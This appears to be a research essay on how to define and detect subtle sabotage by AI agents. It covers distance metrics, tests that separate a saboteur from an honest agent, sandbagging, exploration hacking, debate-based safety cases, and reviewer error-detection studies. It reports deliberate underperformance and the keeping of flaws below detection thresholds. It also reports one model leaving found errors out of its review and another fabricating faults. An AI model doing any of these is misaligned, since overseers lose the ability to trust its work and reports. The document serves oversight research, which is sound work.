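Like the bound in *SCOPE*, this is a Lipschitz condition that holds by construction. *SCOPE*'s distance weights every difference in behaviour equally, while this distance weights each difference by what happens afterwards.

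Ferns and colleagues also tried replacing the Kantorovich distance with a version of total variation distance, which treats any two states that aren't bisimilar as equally far apart. On a grid of 25 squares, this was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But at high values of γ, as they raised the distance threshold for merging states, the method went abruptly from merging none to merging all of them.

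To compare outputs, we need distances between actions. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) describes an extension by Taylor and colleagues that applies the expression in square brackets to pairs of a state and an action, so the two actions can differ. Suppose the action is installing a program in a hospital. Each patient will be either well, with a reward of 1 every day, or permanently harmed, with a reward of 0. With γ = c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1, these two states are at distance 1. If 1% of patients come to harm with one program and 3% with the other, and the first day's reward is the same, the programs are at distance 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. If the harm were mild, with a daily reward of 0.9, the distance would be 0.0018. Renaming a program doesn't change the rewards or the patients' outcomes, so the renamed program is at distance 0 from the original.

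The extension, called lax bisimulation, also improves the distance between states. Suppose two infusion pumps are identical except that their "start" and "stop" buttons are swapped. The original metric compares buttons by position, so it puts the pumps far apart. The lax version matches each action with its closest counterpart on the other pump, so the distance between the pumps is 0. According to *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the lax distance is never larger than the original and still bounds the difference in V\*.

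*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) argues that taking the maximum over actions takes a lot of computation and is overly pessimistic for evaluating a particular policy. That pessimism seems more reasonable if a hostile agent might choose the next action. In AI safety, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a bisimulation metric to study whether an agent that doesn't seek power in one environment will also avoid seeking it in a similar one.

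Computing any of these distances requires the true rewards and the true probabilities of what happens next. The overseer's scores can't replace the true rewards, because they don't reflect harm that the overseer can't see.

### Who supplies the metric?

Somebody therefore has to decide which consequences count and how much. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) met the same problem in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which proposes that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. If M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the algorithm makes each possible decision about person x, they require

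D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for all people x and y, where D can be the total variation distance. For example, if two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. This is a Lipschitz condition that the designer imposes on the algorithm.

The metric d depends on the task, since two people may be very similar as borrowers but not as applicants for a pilot's job. Dwork and colleagues take d as given and acknowledge that finding it is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and want it to be public and open to revision.

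Several replies try to do without a complete metric. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) assumes a regulator who can recognise unfair treatment but can't write down a formula for it, and the algorithm learns from the regulator's objections. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2020) builds an approximate metric from a person's answers to a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom. The person must know the subject well and be free of explicit bias. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) allows only a limited number of queries to the metric, and guarantees similar treatment on average between large groups instead of between every two individuals.

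Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that people's judgments of similarity can carry the same biases the metric is supposed to prevent, and that choosing a metric already requires moral judgments about what is fair.

These replies would work less well against sabotage. A person who overlooks the extra zero will judge the two dose programs to be almost identical, and a metric learned from that judgment will put them close together. A guarantee that holds on average is also weak protection against someone who can choose the cases where it fails.

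Answers are easier to judge than programs. Before seeing any code, a pharmacist could state how much harm h(x) a wrong answer to order x would do. The distance between two programs could then be the average of h(x) over all orders, with h(x) counted as zero where the programs agree. If a wrongly refused dose has harm 1 and a wrongly allowed one has harm 1,000, the program that refuses 40 milligrams is at distance 0.01 from the good one, and the program with the extra zero is at distance 10. The difference in value is at most this distance, by the same argument as for η.

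We can also use the pharmacist's numbers to decide where to test. If half of the tests use whole-number doses picked at random from 41 to 1,000 milligrams, where a wrong answer could be fatal, 15 tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding the extra zero, compared with 299 for random orders. These 15 tests would almost certainly miss the version with the secret order number. An overdose does the same harm whatever the order number is, so h gives no reason to try that one.

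## What makes a bad output subtle to a particular overseer?

A pharmacist may spot the extra zero in `limit = 400`, while a programmer who doesn't know the drug misses it. The program is equally dangerous in both cases and equally far from the good one. Subtlety also depends on the overseer, so a distance between programs can't determine whether the flaw is subtle.

### Four definitions

Suppose z is a bad output and y is a good one for the same task. Each of these conditions could serve as a definition of a subtle flaw:

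1. Near miss: z lies within a set distance of some good output, so d(y, z) ≤ r.
2. Equal score: z scores nearly as well as some good output but is worth much less. In symbols, R(y) − R(z) ≤ ε and V(y) − V(z) ≥ Δ, where ε is small and Δ is large.
3. Honest comparison: no test available to the overseer separates the agent's outputs from those of an honest agent that makes honest mistakes. If a test T flags the agent's outputs with probability P(T) and the honest agent's with probability Q(T), then |P(T) − Q(T)| ≤ τ for every available test, where τ is small.
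4. Explanation: the overseer would not recognise the flaw even after the best explanation. If R(z | e) is the score after an explanation e, then R(z | e) ≥ R(y) − ε for every accurate explanation.

Consider a hospital that scores the dose program with two automatic tests, at 30 and 1,000 milligrams. If the hospital investigates an agent, a programmer who doesn't know the drug reads its code. The conditions then give different answers for these flaws:

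| Flaw | Near miss (up to 6 edits) | Equal score | Looks honest | Survives explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `limit = 400` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `limit = 45` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores earlier doses | no | yes | yes | no |
| Allows any dose for one secret order number | no | yes | no | no |

The programmer would accept that 400 is wrong as soon as someone showed her the drug's official limit. Suppose that the studies bearing on the limit of 45 conflict, and only a specialist can see that they favour 40. Then no explanation would convince her that 45 is wrong. She would notice the secret order number, because honest programmers don't write lines like that.

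The near-miss condition doesn't mention an overseer, so it classifies an output the same way for the pharmacist and the programmer. It also leaves out sabotage that no small edit would repair. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) defines research sabotage as any deliberate action that would make an experiment reach the wrong main result. Its examples include bugs in the code and designing the experiment to answer a different question. Fixing the second could take a new experiment. The definition excludes messy code, mistakes that the researcher corrects in time and reasonable errors that leave the main result unchanged. Whether an act counts as sabotage under this definition doesn't depend on how hard it is to find.

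The equal-score condition depends on the overseer through R. It suits an agent in training, which learns only from the score. But the extra zero meets the condition whether someone typed it deliberately or by mistake. And if an overseer gives every program full marks, every sufficiently bad program is subtle, even gibberish. This fairly describes what the overseer would miss, but it means a flaw can count as subtle without being clever.

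The threshold Δ is also a problem, because an agent that loses a little on each of many tasks may never reach it. Shenoy and colleagues count acts such as wasting part of the budget or adding noise as minor sabotage, even though the main result could be recovered without correcting them.

### Telling an agent from an honest one

The honest-comparison condition is about an agent's habits, not about one output. Let s be the signal the overseer receives, such as a set of test results. It has probability P(s) if the output comes from the suspected agent and Q(s) if it comes from the honest one. The total variation distance between the two is

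TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|,

where A can be any set of signals.

This distance determines how often the overseer has to be wrong. Suppose that the output is equally likely to come from either agent, and the overseer accuses its author whenever the signal is in A. The overseer can make a mistake by accusing the honest agent or by failing to accuse the other one, so the probability of a mistake is

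½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ (1 − (P(A) − Q(A))).

The best A maximizes P(A) − Q(A), which reduces the error to (1 − TV)/2. The overseer can do no better than a coin toss when TV is 0, while some rule never fails when TV is 1.

For example, suppose an honest programmer adds the extra zero to 1% of dose programs, while a saboteur adds it to all of them. An overseer who tests only doses of 30 and 1,000 milligrams gets the same results from both, so TV is 0 and the least possible error is 50%. An overseer who also tests 41 milligrams sees all of the saboteur's programs fail, but only 1% of the honest programmer's. TV is then 0.99, and the least possible error is 0.5%.

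Equal odds make sabotage easier for the overseer to identify than it would be if saboteurs were rare. If only one programmer in 10,000 is a saboteur, about 99% of the programs with an extra zero still come from honest programmers. The overseer should reject the program because it is dangerous whoever wrote it, but has little reason to accuse its author of sabotage.

Total variation distance (TV) also limits the harm, by the same argument as for the probability that two programs disagree. If the values of two outputs can differ by at most H, an agent's outputs are worth at most H · TV less on average than an honest agent's, where TV now compares the outputs themselves. So an agent whose output probabilities match an honest agent's on every task does no more harm than the honest agent. But a TV of 0.01 can still allow serious harm if H is large, even though the lowest possible error rate for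 telling the two agents apart from one output is 49.5%.

These formulas assume that the overseer knows both sets of probabilities and can use everything in the signal. The programmer who doesn't know the drug has the whole file, but she doesn't know that honest programmers nearly always write 40. For her, the maximum should cover only the tests she can carry out, as in the honest-comparison condition. This restricted distance can be 0 even when the outputs themselves are far apart, in which case it doesn't limit the harm.

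### Overseers who see more

Some overseers are better than others at every task. Suppose one overseer sees the result of the test at 41 milligrams, and another hears about it from an assistant who reports the wrong result 20% of the time. The assistant reports a failure 80% of the time for the saboteur's program and 20.6% of the time for the honest programmer's. TV falls from 0.99 for the first overseer to 0.594 for the second, and the least possible error rises from 0.5% to about 20%.

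The second overseer's signal is a garbling of the first one's, meaning that one could produce it from the first signal by adding noise or discarding details, without looking at the program again. If the first overseer receives signal s with probability Pr₁(s | y) for output y, the second receives signal t with probability

Pr₂(t | y) = Σ M(t | s) · Pr₁(s | y),

where the sum is over s and the probabilities M(t | s) are the same for every output. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Garbling can't increase total variation distance. So if an agent looks honest to the first overseer, it also looks honest to the second.

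Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of overseers unranked. A pharmacist would notice `limit = 400` but might well miss the single equals sign in the Linux backdoor, and a programmer might do the reverse. Neither one's information is a garbling of the other's, so neither is the better overseer in general, and they would call different flaws subtle. Together they see at least as much as either does alone.

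The ordering also ignores how much work it takes to use information. Someone who has a program's text could in principle work out its answer to every input, so a list of test results adds no information in Blackwell's sense. But working out those answers can take far too long, so the results of well-chosen tests may be more useful to a real overseer than the text.

### Hidden action

Economists have studied a similar problem under the name of hidden action. In a 1979 model by Bengt Holmström, an owner sees a company's profit but not how hard the manager works. Profit also depends on luck, so the owner can only compare how likely each profit is under each level of effort. Pay should depend on a signal only if the signal carries information about effort, and adding a signal improves the contract if it carries information about effort that profit doesn't.

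Total variation distance gives a simple version of this for sabotage. If the overseer can vary the agent's reward by at most B, the agent's expected reward falls by at most B · TV when it stops behaving honestly. If it gains g from the sabotage, the overseer can deter it only if

B · TV ≥ g.

With a TV of 0.01, the reward at stake must be at least 100 times what the agent gains. With a TV of 0, no reward is large enough. The calculation also assumes that the agent cares about the reward, which a manager does but a saboteur may not.

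Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) studied players who meet repeatedly and see only a noisy public signal of what the others did. A deviation is identifiable if it changes the probabilities of the signal. They showed that if players are patient enough and the signal meets certain conditions, almost every outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to can be an equilibrium. One condition is that the signal probabilities for a player's different actions are linearly independent, so that no mixture of other actions produces the same signal probabilities as the action the player is supposed to take. Another lets players tell which of two players deviated.

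Linear independence requires at least as many signals as actions. Suppose an overseer sees only whether a program has a flaw, and the agent can work carefully, normally or carelessly, with flaw rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. An agent that is careful half the time and careless the other half has the same 2% flaw rate as one that works normally. If it is careless on the programs that matter most, it does more harm, but the overseer sees the same flaw rate. An overseer who also recorded which programs had flaws could detect the difference.

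When an agent can choose among thousands of programs, a pass-or-fail verdict gives the overseer far too little information to satisfy linear independence. But the overseer only needs to identify the deviations that do serious harm, and a distance based on consequences could help decide which those are.

### How many outputs does it take?

Small differences between agents become visible over many outputs. Suppose an honest agent leaves a flaw in 2% of its programs and a saboteur in 3%. If the two agents are equally likely, an overseer who sees one program will misjudge which agent wrote it at least 49.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But each additional program changes the odds. A flaw multiplies the odds of sabotage by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and a sound program multiplies them by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

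If the agent is in fact the saboteur, the average evidence per program is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

0.03 log₂(0.03/0.02) + 0.97 log₂(0.97/0.98) ≈ 0.0032 bits.

To move from even odds to odds of 100 to 1, the overseer needs log₂ 100, or about 6.64, bits of evidence. At an expected 0.0032 bits per program, the expected evidence reaches that level after about 6.64/0.0032, or 2,080, programs.

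Among 2,080 programs, we would expect about 62 flaws from the saboteur and 42 from the honest agent. In about 8% of cases, the saboteur would by chance produce so few flaws that the evidence favoured honesty. An overseer who started with odds of 1 to 100 on sabotage would need twice as many programs to reach 100 to 1.

The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Saboteur's flaw rate (honest rate 2%) | Programs needed |
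|---|---|
| 4% | 580 |
| 3% | 2,080 |
| 2.5% | 7,790 |

The overseer must also find the flaws. If it notices only one in ten, it sees rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, and needs about 21,000 programs to tell them apart.

When the extra flaw rate is small, the evidence per program grows with its square. An agent that wants to keep the total evidence below a fixed level over n programs can therefore add only about √n flaws, ignoring constants. If it writes 100 times as many programs, it can add only ten times as many flaws. This limit applies only if the overseer knows the honest rate exactly. If the overseer knows only that the honest rate is between 2% and 3%, an agent with a 3% flaw rate looks honest however many programs it writes.

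### Who counts as honest?

Someone has to choose which honest agent to use as the standard, because a careful expert, an average programmer and a well-meaning but weak model make different mistakes at different rates. If the standard is an expert, many well-meaning agents will look like saboteurs, but if it is a weak model, a saboteur can do a lot of harm and still look honest.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, here on tests of dangerous abilities. A simulated agent takes 50 tests and picks one of five actions in each. Every response gets a danger score between 0 and 90. If the total reaches a threshold, the evaluators don't release the agent. Otherwise, it can act freely for a further period. The paper shows that, under some conditions, an agent with dangerous aims does best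 by holding back during the tests.

The comparison is with an incapable agent that always picks the least dangerous action, which scores 0 in 95% of cases. The test divides the probability of the observed scores under one agent by their probability under the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of errors about one agent makes fewer errors about the other.

The test separated the agents almost perfectly with a threshold of 500. It was almost useless with a threshold of 100 and a free period of 100 steps, presumably because an agent that has to stay below 100 must behave much like the incapable agent. Dyer and colleagues also warn that an agent that knows about the test might underperform in more sophisticated ways.

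The poor result at 100 depends on the choice of honest agent. An honest agent that picked among the five actions at random would average about 43 points per test, so it would usually reach the threshold within a few tests and be easy to tell apart from a sandbagger that stays below 100.

A difference from the chosen honest agent doesn't prove bad intent either, because an agent that is simply worse than expected will also fail the comparison. Intent enters the calculation only through the assumption that the honest agent has no bad intent.

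A commenter on *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* questioned whether intent should matter, since error-filled training data would affect a model the same way whether a developer included it on purpose or by mistake. The reply agreed that deliberate and ordinary underperformance can look very similar and need similar solutions. But it said that a model isn't sandbagging if it scores much lower than it could because a user didn't let it write out its reasoning. The distinction matters more for deciding who is responsible than for deciding whether to use the output.

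### AISI's definition of honesty

One proposed definition of honesty has a similar form. Prover-estimator debate trains AI systems by having them argue, and its theorems are about whether answers are correct. AISI wants a weaker property, so that a system could at least return its genuine best guess when certainty is impossible. Its initial suggestion is that no small circuit should beat chance by more than O(ε) at distinguishing correct runs of M(x) from incorrect ones. Here M(x) is the computation that answers question x, a small circuit is a computation from a specified class that uses little compute, and O(ε) means at most some constant times ε.

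The idea seems to be that an honest agent corrects the errors it can find. If an easy check could identify the wrong answers, the agent could have run it and changed them. The remaining errors should therefore be ones that no easy check would catch.

An overseer's failure to tell two things apart protects a saboteur in the honest-comparison condition, while an agent's failure to do so is a sign of honesty in AISI's definition. Subtle sabotage requires a flaw that the agent's checks could find and the overseer's can't. For example, an agent with access to the drug's official limit can check `limit = 400`, but the programmer who doesn't know the drug can't. If neither could have found the flaw, it is more likely to be an honest mistake. Combined this way, the two definitions come closer to the meaning of "deliberate" and "subtle" than either does alone.

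The combination still has problems with carelessness. If a tired programmer could have looked up the limit but didn't, a simple check would find the flaw even though nobody intended it. AISI's definition also has to cover many questions at once. If it covered only the dose program, a tiny circuit could compare the limit with 40 and find every wrong limit, including one from a programmer who had no way of knowing the right number. Covering millions of different questions prevents this because a small circuit can't store all the answers.

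AISI also expects more strategic mistakes to do more harm, which would make intentional mistakes worse than accidental ones. It wants researchers to formalise this intuition, in the hope that ruling out only intentional mistakes would need weaker assumptions than ruling out all mistakes.

### Is withheld advice sandbagging?

Pfau and Irving's example of research advice that leaves out overlooked problems led to a dispute about what kind of failure it is. They see it as exploitation of free parameters rather than sandbagging, because sandbagging usually means doing badly on a well-defined reward and this advice earns a high reward.

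A commenter replied that the example is sandbagging, because an overseer who could recognise the problems would prefer a fuller version that mentioned them. In the commenter's view, the central case of a harmful output with nearly the highest possible reward is instead one where the agent does well on everything that anyone can check, but also adds a security flaw or spoils an experiment. The problem is so subtle that the overseer can't recognise it even after the best possible explanation.

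The commenter added that, under this explanation condition, the overseer doesn't have to understand the flaw fully. Pointing out real flaws only has to work better than pointing out imaginary ones, once training has taught the agent to avoid anything that looks suspicious. An overseer who believes every criticism would fail this requirement, because false accusations would work just as well as true ones.

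Pfau and Irving's side answered that research sabotage can differ from ordinary sandbagging in two ways. A harmful output might be easy for a model to find, while an argument that a human would recognise is hard to find. Or the overseer might be able to catch any single catastrophic step but not a plan spread over many steps, for instance because nobody can examine all the earlier actions together. The commenter denied only that the advice example was one of these cases.

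Part of the disagreement comes from treating "the visible reward" as a single number. Suppose reviewers who read one piece of advice at a time give both versions 9 out of 10, but 95% of them prefer the fuller version when they see the two side by side. Leaving out the problems then doesn't affect the reward if it comes from separate scores, but lowers it if it comes from comparisons. So the way reviewers assign scores is part of the overseer, and changing it can turn one kind of failure into the other.

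Comparison helps only if someone produces the fuller advice, and nobody will if the only agent that could have found the problems leaves them out. This is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain answers during training so that training can't reinforce them. For the advice as Pfau and Irving describe it, the commenter has the better argument, because researchers can usually recognise an overlooked problem when somebody mentions it. But calling the omission sandbagging doesn't help the overseer find what was left out.

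Whether the omission is labeled sandbagging or a free parameter matters because the label suggests a remedy. According to *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, if a model that is not wildly superhuman is capable of a task, and humans can check whether it has done it, existing training methods can nearly always get the model to do it. If the hypothesis is true, and the omission is sandbagging on a task that reviewers can check, training should fix it. If the omission is a free parameter, there is no reason to expect more training on the same reward to change it.

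One objection to the hypothesis is that it is either false or true by definition. It is true by definition if a model counts as capable of a task whenever a little extra training gets it to do the task, which is how papers often use the term. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* raises another concern, that models that reason at length before answering may be harder to train in this way, and that the long reasoning probably makes exploration hacking harder to prevent.

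### Counting bad actions

Developers may not need to define sabotage if they can show that an agent makes too few errors to do serious harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The agent is trained through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge, meant to simulate human judgment, decides who wins.

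The argument has these steps:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays it well makes errors in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below ε while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last step deals with sabotage. Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell which errors the training signal misses or what those errors would do, so they assume that every error is as harmful as possible. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, such as a false research paper that gets through the checks. The setting is safe enough if the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run.

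For example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, ε is 0.1% and Z is 5. We would expect one error per run. If the errors occur independently, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. With an error rate of 1%, it would be about 97%. (These numbers are only illustrations, since the sketch doesn't estimate ε or Z.)

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. UK AISI's Alignment Team notes in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case an advanced model can control where they occur. An average error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 runs allows 1,000 errors in total, enough for five in each of 200 runs. So the argument needs a limit on the errors in each run, not just on their average. Buhl and colleagues also require that the runs can't coordinate, because otherwise errors from different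 runs could add up to Z.

They suggest a version that adds up losses instead of counting bad actions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can lose, k the number of decisions before the agent is retrained and ε′ the error rate that training achieves. After T decisions, the total loss compared with a fully aligned agent would be at most of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first part covers the delay before retraining, and its average per decision shrinks as T grows. The second part comes from the remaining error rate, assuming every error is as bad as possible. It grows in proportion to T, so even a very small error rate eventually adds up.

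This approach doesn't require identifying intent. Buhl and colleagues argue that, with a mostly trustworthy reward, developers need to show that the agent isn't passing up substantial reward by leaving better answers untried, and don't have to define scheming. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

The count still depends on what an action is, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question for training inside the data centre. Writing the dose program could be one action, or each line could be a separate action. Z can also fall as the agent becomes more capable and finds more harmful things to do with a single action. For a program that a hospital uses without further checks, Z is 1, because one extra zero can kill a patient. The argument doesn't apply to such cases, and they limit it to settings where a few errors can't do serious damage.

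A more basic gap is that the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so ε doesn't count sentences that mislead without being false. The drug leaflet that truthfully reports fewer deaths in patients under 65, but leaves out the additional deaths among older patients, could have an error count of zero.

Buhl and colleagues propose to check the agent's final paper with debates on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, but they acknowledge that such questions might not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading. They also suggest asking whether the paper is informative about the original question, which might expose some omissions. Debating each step of the research, and not just the finished paper, should reduce the problem somewhat. But they think other methods may be needed for errors that are harmful only in combination, and say they are developing one called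 unexploitable search.

The paper also lists misleading statements over a long period as an objection to the claim that sabotage takes Z bad actions. It replies that resetting the data centre between runs leaves the agent fewer chances to coordinate, and that developers could also try to prevent suspicious correlations between outputs. But an agent that favours the same hidden aim in every run may not need to coordinate. To count its misleading statements, an overseer would have to be able to recognise one, or at least know how often an honest researcher would write something similar.

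## How well do reviewers and reward models tell near misses from good work?

Researchers measure how often reviewers recognise flaws by giving them work with known flaws and checking which ones they mention. The researchers either plant flaws in otherwise sound work or collect published papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. Because they already know the flaws, the researchers don't have to rely on anyone's opinion of the reviews.

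A flaw appears in a reviewer's report only if she notices the passage containing it (with probability n), then recognises the flaw (r), and then mentions it (m), so the overall probability is n · r · m. If n = 0.5, r = 0.8 and m = 0.75, this is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if she noticed every flawed passage, recognised 30% of the flaws and mentioned all the ones she recognised. Most of the experiments below measure only the product.

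### Errors planted in manuscripts

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of them. Removing the authors' names, asking reviewers to sign their reports or telling them they were in a study made no significant difference. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 16% of the reviewers found none of the weaknesses.

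The same survey describes a similar trial from 1998, by Baxt and colleagues, in which 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper. Sixty-eight percent of them did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions, the part most readers would act on.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial that also tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, and knew the papers were part of a study. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the other two.

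According to ASAPbio's summary of the trial, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group after training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. A Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concludes that training reviewers may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

The reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Finding the flaw may have led some reviewers to reject the paper. But reviewers may also stop listing faults once they have found enough to reject a paper, so these counts probably understate how many errors they notice.

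Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of finding each error (2.58 out of 9), three reviewers together would find 64% of the errors. But suppose that each reviewer finds half of the errors 57% of the time, and that nobody ever finds the other half. Each reviewer still finds about 29% on average, but three together find only 46%, and no number of reviewers finds more than half.

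### Warning a reviewer that something is wrong

Larissa Braz and colleagues separated some of these steps in a 2021 experiment on code review. They asked 146 developers to review code that failed to check its input properly, which left it open to attack. They then told developers who missed the problem that the code contained a vulnerability, and let them look again. Many then found it, so they had the knowledge but had not applied it. Sixty participants, or 41%, still could not find it.

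The warning gave no location, so those 60 developers may never have noticed the relevant lines, or may have read them and seen nothing wrong. To tell these two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to point to the lines and ask again.

The instructions also matter for language models. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an early test with 13 flawed papers in which GPT-4 did poorly when asked for a general review and better when asked to look for errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested newer systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in its findings, results or conclusions. Reviews from three systems built on a large general-purpose model mentioned the error 15% to 21% of the time, and reviews from ProReviewer, a smaller model trained for reviewing, mentioned it 27% of the time. ProReviewer had identified some of the remaining errors in its working log but left them out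 of the final review.

### Models that look for errors in papers

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 ask models to find errors instead of writing a general review, or score every fault that a review mentions:

- For *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues had two language models alter machine-learning papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held.
- Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged. They call the collection SPOT.
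- Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested their system, PAT, on the mathematical errors in SPOT.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers.

| Test | Errors | Share found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted | 39% (GPT 5, up to ten guesses per paper) |
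| Son and colleagues | 91 real | 21% (o3) |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, mathematical | 90% (PAT) |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 71% (GPT-5.5) |

The first two rows are from 2025 and the others from 2026, but the difference between their scores isn't a reliable measure of progress. Jayaram and colleagues compare their 90% with o3's 21% on SPOT. The 21% covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On errors in equations and proofs, o3 already had a 63% chance of finding a given error within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also gave credit for any logically equivalent description of an error, which the original grader did not.

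Their comparison between PAT and a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model PAT runs on, is fairer because both read the same papers and had the same grader. PAT found 26 of the 29 errors, and Gemini alone found 16. PAT divides a paper into overlapping sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and has separate agents check each section with access to the whole paper. In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about linear maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

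Results also depend heavily on the model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 357 errors planted in 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. Given identical instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, so a score for "AI reviewers" in general means little.

### What the models miss

The systems in Litvak's test together found 93 of the 100 errors. In each of the other seven cases, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. One paper lost its statement about preregistration (registering a study's plan in advance) and its assurance that the researchers had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. None of the systems flagged the omission, although a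 careful human reviewer should have.

To notice a deletion, the reviewer has to know what should have been there, as with the medical advice that never tells the patient to go to hospital. Deletions also made the test harder overall. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models found them easily, and the test could not distinguish between the systems.

Long inputs cause a different kind of failure. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 faults in 150 papers: typing errors, sentences with their meaning reversed, and absurd sentences unrelated to the paper. A model found half of the faults when it read one document at a time, but only 2.8% when it read large batches. With large batches, it also made up faults instead of reporting that it hadn't finished, such as a "telepathic squirrel" that was in none of the documents.

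False alarms also limit how useful a high detection rate is. On SPOT, only about one in 16 of the errors that o3 reported matched a confirmed error. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments about problems other than the planted errors were right. The 11 systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments, including repetitions, so anyone combining them would have to read about 364 comments per paper to find nine or so planted errors.

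*Auditing AI peer reviewers* addresses this by also running the reviewers on clean copies. The evidence for PAT comes from a survey of authors who used it before submitting to two computer science conferences. Among respondents, 56% at the first conference and 65% at the second said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. More than a third of respondents at the second conference said it had found a significant gap in their theory.

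Averaging the opinions of several models may help less than pooling their findings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was worth only about two independent votes because the judges shared errors. In a vote, models that share a mistake can outvote the one model that sees the flaw. If the reviewers pool their comments instead, only one model has to see the flaw, but somebody has to decide which comments are correct.

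A reviewer may do better by testing what a system does than by reading a description of it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model could choose patients and see another model's predictions for them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same flaw, a risk factor whose effect had been reversed. This was the smallest of the planted reversals, with an original effect of 0.29 compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. A script that tested the prediction model against a list of established risk factors found every planted flaw.

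### Choosing between two versions

Reviewers can locate a flaw much more easily when they see the sound and flawed versions together. A reviewer who still chooses the flawed version has probably misjudged the difference.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, created 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. They used a language model to extract a design from a published machine-learning paper, then made a small edit that undermined it. An edit might give one method more tuning than a competing method, or choose a measure that doesn't match the claim. The median design is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or about 21 words.

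Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the original design both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Its Fable 5 declined to judge about 8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. These scores may understate how well the models recognize flawed designs in general, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that an earlier group of models found easy. They also estimate from a human check that only 86% of the pairs are valid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%.

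The order of the two designs had a large effect. An older model, Opus 4.6, chose the original in 66% of individual comparisons but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in just one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it usually wasn't guessing. In one pair, the altered design left certain failures out of a success rate. A model called this a red flag when it read the original first, but praised it for isolating the effect perfectly when it read the altered design first.

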